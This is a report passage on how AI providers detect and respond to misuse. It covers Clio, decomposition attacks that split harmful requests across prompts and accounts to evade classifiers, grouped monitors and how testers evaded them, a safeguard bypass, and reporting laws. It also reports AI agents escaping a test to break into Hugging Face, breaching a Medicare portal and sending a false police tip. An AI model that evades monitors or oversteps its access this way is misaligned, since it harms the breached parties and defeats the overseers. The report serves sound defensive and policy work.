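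Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for usage in general. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic. Another program turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups. A model then names and describes each group, and an analyst can browse the groups from broad themes down to narrow ones.

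In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 100 million would cost roughly $49,000 at the same rate.

Clio has helped Anthropic find misuse that its other checks missed. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found a coordinated spam operation and removed the accounts. Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers, which had flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often let through translations of sexually explicit text.

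Clio flags possible misuse but does not block it. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, because a group can include innocent people. Clio also relies on patterns, so it cannot catch one person who asks once for something catastrophic. It is therefore a poor substitute for a classifier that blocks weapons requests, but it is useful for discovering kinds of abuse that nobody had thought to train a classifier for.

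### Harm spread over requests, accounts and models

Attackers can also split one job into harmless-looking parts, as the GTG-1002 espionage group did. If innocent people ask for the same parts, a better classifier that checks one message at a time can't fix this, because the evidence of misuse is in the combination of requests.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured the problem with 50 difficult biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse. A weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and assembled the answers. Asking GPT-5 directly gave the right answer about 1% of the time, while using it as the stronger model gave the right answer about 51% of the time. Guessing explains some of the rise, because the questions were multiple choice and refusals scored zero, but the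 weak model alone did little better than chance.

The researchers then tried to detect the parts of the divided requests. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary safety classifier scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on similar attacks.

Grouping a user's requests recovered some of the missing evidence. A simple version keeps only the latest requests, so an attacker can push out the suspicious ones by sending harmless ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a classifier read them together. With a larger classifier, this raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. Padding with harmless requests still caused many more false alarms, and the method works only if the provider can trace the requests to one user.

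Misuse is harder to trace to an individual when people use the model through another company's product, because all of their requests may arrive under that company's account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises such companies to give each of their users an ID and store an ID with every request. Otherwise the provider may be able to tell that someone is building malware, but not which of thousands of users it is.

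An attacker can also spread the parts of an attack over several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack for hacking exercises. A weaker model solved none of the exercises on its own, but it solved 37 to 40% of them when it delegated the parts to stronger agents, none of which was given the whole task. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught attacks divided up within one conversation.

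The defence works while conversations are in progress. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether to refuse the current request. About 99% of traffic never reaches this last step, so it has almost no extra delay.

In simulated traffic with ten innocent conversations for every malicious one, the grouped monitor caught 81 to 87% of attack campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1% of innocent conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a similar error rate. With a hundred innocent conversations for every malicious one, the grouped monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor caught 55%, with wrongful refusals in 1.5% of innocent conversations.

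Grouping helps, but these error rates are far too high for the provider in the example, where misuse is a thousand times rarer than in the harder test. An error rate of 1.5% would disrupt 1.5 million innocent conversations a day. A provider could use the method to flag cases for review, or apply it only to traffic that an earlier stage has marked as suspicious.

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor also attacked it for two months. They could sometimes split an attack across groups by changing its vocabulary, so the researchers compared each request with several related groups. Surprisingly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try them tend to reuse variations of the same text under new accounts.

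Grouping requests fails when a provider cannot link the accounts that sent them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that defenders then need something more, such as reliable evidence of identity or a cost for opening new accounts. A provider also cannot group requests that it never receives. Attackers use several companies' models, as OpenAI has reported, so a provider will lack some of the evidence unless companies share it.

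### Flags that come too early or too late

Tests usually measure whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation at all. With agents, the timing of the flag also matters, since nobody can recall stolen data once the agent has sent it.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a test built from about 6,200 agent transcripts, including harmless ones and ones where the agent refuses. Each harmful transcript has a marked window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. A flag counts only inside this window. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data out at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt a customer who had done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 would be too late.

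On the usual measure, monitors that looked at the agent's actions did very well, scoring 0.95 on divided requests and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that looked at the conversation's content scored 0.52 on prompt injection, hardly better than chance. But every monitor did poorly at flagging divided requests in time to stop them. A provider that relies on the usual score may therefore expect to stop attacks that it will only record.

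Even the timed results probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. Pramod and colleagues point out that no list of harmful aims is complete and that real attackers can devise attacks that a benchmark doesn't include. They also allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which would be 10 million conversations a day in the example above.

### Human investigation

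The automatic stages usually establish only that a case looks like misuse, and often nobody can tell a hired security tester from a thief until an investigator reviews it. The investigator can read the account's history, compare it with other accounts and look for evidence elsewhere, such as a domain name that matches a known attack.

Investigators also get leads from outside the earlier stages. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked passwords. These leads can expose misuse that got past every automatic check.

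The findings should then improve those checks. Guru and colleagues report that, after studying banned accounts, Anthropic extended its classifiers and probes to cover the behaviour of its highest-risk users. It is also developing signals to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack on their own.

### Estimating what the pipeline misses

Misuse that a provider fails to detect looks like normal traffic in its records, so the provider can count only the misuse it detects. A fall in detected cases could mean that attackers have given up or that they have learned to hide. The provider would have to measure the 95% catch rate in the example on test cases, and the rate would hold for real attackers only if they behaved like those cases.

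Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is an unbiased way to look for missed attacks, but it is extremely slow. In the example, the two stages miss 145 malicious conversations out of 100 million, so reviewers would have to read about 690,000 on average to find one. They can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the limit, but this won't reveal attacks that received very low scores.

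Planted test cases are more practical. The provider has testers open ordinary accounts and attempt misuse in a controlled way, without telling the reviewers. Suppose the pipeline catches 120 of 200 planted cases, or 60%, and investigators confirm 600 real cases in the same period. The estimated total is:

600 ÷ 0.60 = 1,000 real cases, of which the pipeline missed about 400

With 200 tests, the true catch rate for cases like the planted ones could plausibly be from 53% to 67%, which puts the total between about 900 and 1,130. A larger source of uncertainty is that the planted cases may not resemble the real ones. If real attackers are harder to catch and the pipeline finds only 30% of them, there were 2,000 cases and it missed 1,400.

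Tests of misuse detectors should come from people who didn't build the detectors, and they should include divided requests, several accounts and long gaps between messages. The provider should report the catch rate separately for each evasion method, because an average can hide a method that always evades detection. It can also check these rates against attacks that victims or police discover independently, by looking up how many the detectors had flagged at the time. A few dozen such cases would be more useful than thousands of tests that the provider's own staff copied from last year's attacks.

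### Privacy and stored data

Monitoring exposes private conversations, and linking evidence over time requires storing them. If a provider deletes its records after 30 days, it can't connect the first and last steps of an attack that takes three months. Keeping records for years, however, means a thief or a curious employee could read more users' medical questions, business plans and source code.

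Providers can store less of a user's history. The 30-prompt record that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested is far smaller than a full history, but it contains exactly the material that would look worst out of context. Some organisations have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. Clio excludes trusted organisations with such agreements, which protects their privacy but means the provider may miss misuse in their conversations.

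To protect privacy, Clio's model leaves private details out of its descriptions, the system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups.

For safety investigations, however, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum group size and final check, and authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Otherwise, the company could not ban anyone. Clio still reduces the amount of private text that staff read, but a customer's privacy then depends on how strictly the company limits who can look and for what reason.

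The layers can also fail in ordinary use. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that they had filled with real public chats and invented medical ones. They planted conversations designed to be grouped with a target's and to make the model include the target's details in its description of the group. Knowing only the target's age, sex and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and their confident answers were almost always right. The model that checks for private information missed major leaks. The share of vulnerable chats fell as the total number of chats grew.

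Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that let outside researchers study usage through Clio, and published some of the resulting descriptions. It reported that outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attacks in which an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, plants conversations in a study whose design they know.

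Their objection is good, because an attacker needs to see the descriptions and the pilot lets more people see them. It applies mainly to published statistics, since an outsider who plants conversations learns nothing from Clio's results when only a few investigators see them.

### The burden on security researchers

Security researchers object that monitoring burdens them most because they make the same requests as attackers. The evidence supports them, as Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged several groups of programming questions related to security or networks.

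An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 1% of innocent conversations come from security researchers, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of theirs and 0.08% of everyone else's. The overall false-flag rate is about 0.1%. But a researcher who has 50 conversations a day gets a false flag every day on average, while an equally busy customer in another field gets one every 25 days.

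OpenAI acknowledges that no system can guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work. It therefore combines several imperfect safeguards, keeps ordinary educational and defensive help available, and gives qualified defenders wider access. Anthropic likewise relies on verification for work that could help attackers or defenders.

Verifying the identity of security researchers is better than blocking all security work or monitoring none of it, but it puts a burden on the researchers. A researcher at a large firm can prove who they are more easily than a student who looks for flaws in the evenings. Providers could at least measure separately how often they wrongly flag security work, tell customers when a safeguard has changed or blocked an answer, and have a person review appeals quickly.

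## Responding to a confirmed case and reporting it

When an investigator confirms a case of misuse, the provider has to act before it knows the full extent of the misuse. Suppose the company behind the flaw-finding model discovers that a customer has obtained a working exploit for software that many hospitals use. The same account has also asked about one hospital's network. The company can't tell whether the customer has already used the exploit or has other accounts.

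### Preserving evidence and rating severity

The provider should save the evidence before it does anything the customer will notice. Closing an account may trigger automatic deletion of its records, and a warning gives the customer time to wipe their own machines. The response team should copy the requests, answers, tool actions, payments and login addresses to storage that its members can read but not change. It should also record which versions of the model and classifiers were running, so that investigators can later work out why they failed to block the exploit.

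Saving too much is also a problem, because a reseller's account records may include the conversations of thousands of people who have nothing to do with the case. The saved copy should cover only accounts with a documented link to the case, and somebody should have to justify keeping the copy after a fixed period.

Much of the response to a confirmed case depends on preparation. Saul (2026), who heads the team that handles incidents for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends listing the keys and accounts that software uses and mapping where data flows. Saul also recommends a decision tree for containment that covers what the team can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing.

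The next step is to rate severity. OpenAI has an incident plan that does this, but its public description doesn't include the levels. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to set their own criteria and scores, and list severity scoring among the areas that need more work. Anthropic's ARiES score helps investigators sort a queue, but it doesn't tell them how quickly to act. A simple scale could look like this:

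| Severity | Example | Who decides, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | The customer is inside a hospital's network now | The person on call, within an hour |
| High | The customer has a working exploit, with no sign of use | The head of misuse, the same day |
| Moderate | The customer is building malware for an unknown target | An investigator, within three days |
| Low | The customer tried and got nothing useful | Automatic measures, with a weekly review |

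The example case rates high, and becomes urgent if the hospital reports anything unusual. Any such scale is limited to what the provider can see. A customer who seems to be at an early stage may have done the rest of the work with another company's model, so the provider should rate doubtful cases one level higher.

### Warning, blocking, banning or watching

A warning makes sense when the customer may be innocent, such as a security tester who never applied for verified access, because it does little harm if the provider is wrong. But a real attacker who receives a warning learns that they have been noticed and, if the warning is detailed, what gave them away. A warning is a poor choice once the customer has something dangerous.

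The provider can instead leave the account open and block certain requests or send them to a weaker model. This cuts off the most dangerous help without anyone having to determine who the customer is. But the customer still has the exploit and can get the remaining pieces elsewhere.

Banning an account ends all help through it and is the obvious response to clear malice, but it often only delays the misuse. Bans did not stop the biology platform or the Mali surveillance platform in Anthropic's September report. A banned customer can also move to another company's model or a free one, where the original provider cannot see what they do. Blocking the payment card and linked accounts makes it harder to return, but may also shut out people who merely share an office network or a reseller. If the attacker is using a stolen key, a ban punishes the key's owner, so the provider should instead cancel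 the key and tell the owner.

Quiet observation is the most controversial choice. By leaving the account open for a few days, investigators may find the attacker's other accounts and other targets. Meanwhile the provider is knowingly serving a criminal. Some invented figures show what is at stake:

- If the provider bans the account now, the gang has a 50% chance of returning unnoticed, and then a 20% chance of carrying out its $200 million attack. The expected loss is 50% × 20% × $200 million = $20 million.
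- If the provider watches for three days, there is a 2% chance that the gang attacks in that time. Otherwise the provider closes every linked account, and the chance of an unnoticed return falls to 20%. The expected loss is (2% + 98% × 20% × 20%) × $200 million, or about $12 million.

On these numbers, watching is better, and remains so until the chance of an attack during the three days exceeds about 6%. Nobody will know that chance precisely, and the provider decides even though the hospital would bear the loss. Watching is therefore hard to defend unless the provider blocks the dangerous requests in the meantime, warns any target it can identify, and sets an end date that the investigators can't extend alone.

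Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 espionage group's operation, but banned accounts as it identified them. During that time, it also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

### Telling victims and learning from the case

The provider may be the only one who knows that the hospital is a target. It should telephone the hospital's security team, since an intruder may be reading the hospital's email, and give them the details they can act on: the flaw, the affected software, the times, and any addresses the attacker used. The hospital doesn't need the whole conversation. If the flaw is new, the provider should also tell the software's maintainers, or other hospitals that use the software will remain exposed.

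Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and a small hospital that shuts down its appointment system over a false alarm is harmed. Whoever calls the hospital should therefore separate what the provider has confirmed from what it suspects. Waiting for certainty is usually worse than risking a false alarm, because the provider can't check the hospital's network, but the hospital can.

Afterwards the team should search older traffic for the same pattern, which may turn up customers who did the same thing months earlier. It should also add the case to the planted tests for its detectors and correct the threat model, for example by changing the "route" entry if the gang used a stolen key. OpenAI's plan includes finding the root cause and making longer-term fixes, but it includes a written retrospective only "if needed". It would be safer to write a short one for every high or urgent case and name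 a person responsible for each fix.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

The reporting rules use different definitions, and their deadlines start at different moments. The California entries below are based on the text of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, and on a summary by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Whom to tell | By when |
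|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Access to, changes to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California SB 53, emergencies | Any of the above, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The police or another suitable authority | 24 hours after discovery |
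| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
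| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | As above | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | As above | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | As above | 15 days |

Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model played a part is enough to require a first report. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California lets a developer amend its first report, so the deadline doesn't require a finished investigation. OpenAI describes gathering material for a report from "the investigation and remediation phase". A company with 15 days to report could finish that phase first, but one with two or three days will have to report while it is still investigating.

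SB 53's reporting duty applies to all frontier developers, while the law's heaviest requirements apply only to those with large revenues. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

### Misuse that falls outside the rules

Suppose the gang uses its exploit by hand, locks several hospitals' records and causes $200 million in losses. SB 53 doesn't require a report, because people directed the attack and the damage is below the law's threshold. The EU Code probably requires one if the attack seriously disrupts hospitals or somebody dies, but only once the provider learns that its model was involved. If the provider bans the gang before the attack, no rule in the table requires it to tell anyone.

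Blocked attempts, unused malware, unread propaganda and distillation generally fall outside these rules. A large romance fraud does too, unless regulators treat the victims' lost savings as serious harm to property. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights isn't a critical safety incident in California until somebody dies or gets hurt, although the Code requires a report within five days. Older laws fill some of these gaps by placing duties on the victim of an attack. Under HIPAA, a hospital whose patient records leak generally has to tell the patients within 60 days, but the law doesn't require an AI provider to tell the hospital about an attack the provider noticed.

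California's narrow definition drew attention in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the incident, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

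New York's legislature had considered a broader definition. The 2025 bill text from the New York State Senate included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A draft federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would cover some attempted thefts of model weights, even if no one is hurt.

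*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more radical change. Before release, a developer would write a safety case on national security. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to the government within 24 hours. If the flaw-finding company's safety case had claimed that only verified customers could get exploits, the gang's success in getting them would be reportable at once, before any attack.

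This suits misuse much better than counting deaths does, because it detects failed safeguards early. However, it would also generate many more reports, and it encourages vague claims, which are hard to weaken. A regulator would therefore have to reject safety cases that were too vague to be proven wrong.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach came from an agent's misbehaviour rather than a customer's crime, but in either case the owner of the breached system has to fix the vulnerability, find out what data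 left the system and decide whether to tell patients.

OpenAI could have met the American and European reporting deadlines without telling the Australian government. The breach caused no injuries and had minor effects, so it probably isn't a critical safety incident under California law. If it were, OpenAI would report it to a California office, which may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the US federal government. The statute doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU Code's duty to report within five days might apply, but that report would go to EU authorities.

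The delay could also have come from slow detection, slow notification or both, and we can't tell which from the two dates alone. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which nearly all of the delay was in detection. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring notification within 72 hours of discovery wouldn't have helped much, because a company that takes 80 days to notice a breach can comply by reporting it on day 83.

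Hugging Face noticed the breach of its systems before OpenAI did. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible, according to Lawfare. A small clinic might never have noticed such a breach, so providers should have to tell the affected party directly, wherever it is. They should also publish how long they took to notice the breach and to tell the affected party.

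### What the October practices add

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary and cover agents that act without instruction, not misuse. Most of the procedure also applies to misuse, because a response team needs the same records in both cases.

As Hoefer summarises them, the practices call for logs that nobody can alter undetected, a reconstruction of what the agent did, a root-cause analysis and a report afterwards. The developer should strengthen its controls before restarting the agent. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that senior executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart. That is sensible for misuse too, since the team that wants a product back online shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it is safe.

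The practices list coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as separate tasks. The Medicare case shows why coordinating with affected parties needs to be listed separately. The agencies also want developers to have a channel for outsiders to report problems, which would let a hospital reach the right team without going through customer support.

The practices also cover near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. Developers can report these to the three agencies. For misuse, a comparable near-miss would be a customer obtaining an exploit for a vulnerability that the maintainers patched before the exploit could be used. A provider that records only completed attacks would not learn from such a case.

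Teams should work from the document itself rather than the press release, which describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026). The document also counts incidents that affect no one outside the developer.

The White House has used stronger language. In October its new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

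### NIST's workshop on AI incidents

NIST published IR 8621, the report on its May workshop, on 2 November 2026. Like the workshop, the report separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. NIST says the remaining work includes better monitoring and evidence collection, more sharing of incident information, and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), and may produce new material for model developers.

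The plans Raunak and Cihon presented at the workshop follow the same division. One stream would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction. This division is practical because security teams already know how to handle a break-in, while hardly anyone has a tested procedure for handling a customer who is planning one.

The working definitions treat attacks on AI systems and misuse of AI unequally. An attack counts when it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the system, while misuse counts only when it has caused harm. If a gang targeting a hospital had an exploit but had not yet used it, the case would not count as an incident, although that is when a response can do the most good. NIST could fix this by adding imminent harm to the definition of misuse. The misuse stream also concentrates on national security and public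 safety, which could leave out most fraud.

### Voluntary sharing and its obstacles

If a banned gang moves to another company's model, the second company probably won't recognise it quickly unless the first warns it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of continuous exchange from formal reports to an authority, in which the Forum takes no part. The Forum's members share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A fraud ring that uses the product without attacking it doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

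Anyone can read published threat reports, including hospitals and small developers outside the Forum. But the reports are slow to appear. Anthropic's September 2026 report included activity the company had disrupted as early as December 2025, and a gang could have changed its accounts, tools and targets before the report came out. Attackers also read these reports, so companies leave out details that other defenders could use.

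Liability is a large obstacle because, as Hoefer points out, a frank account of what failed can also help someone suing the company. California's exemption of incident reports from public records requests helps, but it doesn't by itself stop a court from demanding the same facts. A 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Business groups want Congress to renew it for ten years and say AI makes the need urgent, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). The law concerns threats to computer systems, so it suits malware and stolen keys better than romance fraud.

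The Frontier Model Forum also warns against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report. A company might keep quiet about a suspicious pattern if telling a rival could count as "discovering" an incident and start the 15-day reporting period. The concern is reasonable, but if a company already knows enough to have to report, telling a rival shouldn't excuse it from doing so.

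Competition discourages sharing because the company that found the problem pays for the investigation while its rivals benefit, and no company wants it known that its model helped a criminal. Privacy is harder to resolve because the names and conversations that would be most useful to share are also what customers most expect a provider to keep private. American law on stored communications, where it applies to AI providers, lets them disclose messages to the government in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but gives them much less freedom to share messages with a competitor.

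Companies can avoid some of this by sharing only technical traces, such as the text of a jailbreak, a malicious domain name or a coded form of a payment identifier. The company that receives them should treat a match as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for a ban. Otherwise, if one provider wrongly flags a security researcher, that person could lose access to every major model at once.

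## Using AI for cyber defence and controlling who gets access

Restricting access to the best AI models makes it harder for criminals to use them to find software flaws. But security researchers without access will also find fewer flaws, and criminals may be the first to find some of the ones they miss. Providers can't avoid this tradeoff by filtering out malicious requests, because maintainers and criminals may send identical ones. Even a request for an exploit may be legitimate, since maintainers run exploits to confirm that a flaw is real and again to check that the fix works.

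Support for defenders reduces the number of unpatched flaws and so lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, which makes it a barrier in a risk plan's threat model. It is also a benefit that the company may want to weigh against misuse when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI included both in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach its High level of cyber risk. Alongside its safeguards, it promised tools for auditing and patching code to give defenders a significant advantage.

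### Five levels of access

| Access | Who gets it | Example from 2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Anyone | Claude Fable 5.2 | Blocks some honest security work |
| Identity or purpose check | Customers who prove who they are, or who accept a product that does one job | Claude Mythos 5.2 inside a code scanner | Neither check reveals what the customer will do with the results |
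| Verified-defender programme | People and organisations that show they do security work | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Takes time and paperwork |
| Early access | Organisations the provider selects | Project Glasswing | Favours firms the provider already knows |
| No release | The provider's own staff | Claude Mythos Preview before April 2026 | Other defenders depend on the provider's choices |

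Providers can offer several levels of access at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. When Fable blocks a cyber request, such as one for an exploit, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

This arrangement lets the company adjust access without training a second model. It also means that only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities, so a universal jailbreak of Fable would give users access to them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early tests recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before. The number of blocks can't confirm that,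 because it would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks.

Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks the fixes. Limiting what users can do with the model is a sensible alternative to vetting every user. It works less well for open-source code, because anyone can get a copy and the person scanning it may not intend to fix the flaws.

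A developer can use a model for cyber defence while keeping it private. Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws when it announced Project Glasswing. But internal use needs protection too. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a pause in some internal work on its Astra model until security controls were strong enough.

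### Who counts as a defender

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two separate programmes for defenders. Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos, and the Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on other models for vetted security professionals. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that the company then combined them into three tiers. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

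| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing, and background checks on staff | Also authority to test such systems, and a reason why the middle tier is not enough |
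| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with one strong credential, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential can also qualify with a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent sample of its work. Someone who looks for flaws alone in their spare time can't get the exploit-development tier.

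These checks are much better at establishing identity than intent. One of the attackers in Anthropic's September threat report had interned at a security company, which would strengthen an application to the programme. The programme therefore also depends on monitoring. Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data, and every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

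Stolen accounts may be a bigger danger than false applications, because an approved account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. Members must replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under this rule, the hacktivist who worked for a month on stolen keys would have had to keep stealing new ones. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will ban long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant login. However, organisations only attest that they have these controls, so the provider partly relies on their honesty.

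Membership also doesn't let a security firm pass its access on. The firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and under the managed-service option, clients receive reports that staff have reviewed and don't prompt the model themselves. This avoids the reseller problem, in which many unknown users share one account.

### How OpenAI separates permission from ability

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels of access in May 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates the difference with a request to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web toolkit. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a program that checks which version of React is installed. With trusted access, the same model built a vulnerable test server and a working exploit.

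The tester then asked both models to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied and took over the site, which was actually a test service. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable. OpenAI first released it to a limited group responsible for critical infrastructure.

The live-website request shows why vetting people isn't enough. A verified tester is allowed to attack a client's site but not a stranger's, and the web address alone doesn't show whether the site's owner has given permission. For this reason, OpenAI pairs its most permissive model with checks on the approved use. A provider could go further by letting each customer register the systems it has authority to test and blocking attacks on anything else.

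### Three weeks without the model

The worst disruption to access so far came from a government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government put both models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations got approval to use Mythos again on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

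The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code. If those findings are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

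Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, so defenders lost some help, although the technique had, by Anthropic's account, given attackers little. Tightening safeguards under pressure often has this effect. Security teams also have reason to keep a second model or a manual procedure ready, since a supplier may have to withdraw their main model overnight.

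### Relying on AI in everyday defence

Most organisations need none of these special permissions. The Defend area of NIST's Cyber AI Profile covers routine uses such as the hospital's tool for sorting security alerts. Security teams also use AI to analyse malware, review code, write detection rules and check patches. Mythos Preview helped a bank taking part in Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

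Before relying on such a tool, the hospital has to find out what the tool misses. Suppose the hospital receives 2,000 alerts a day and the tool dismisses 1,950 of them. Staff re-examine 20 randomly chosen dismissed alerts a day and find no real attacks among the 600 they check in a month. If 0.5% of dismissed alerts were real attacks, or nearly ten a day, a sample of 600 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The hospital should therefore also plant simulated attacks and count how many the tool dismisses.

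AI tools that look for software flaws miss some of them. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and missed about 190. The rate on new code could be lower if the model's training data included descriptions of the published flaws. A scan that finds no flaws is useful evidence that a program is safe, but it doesn't prove it.

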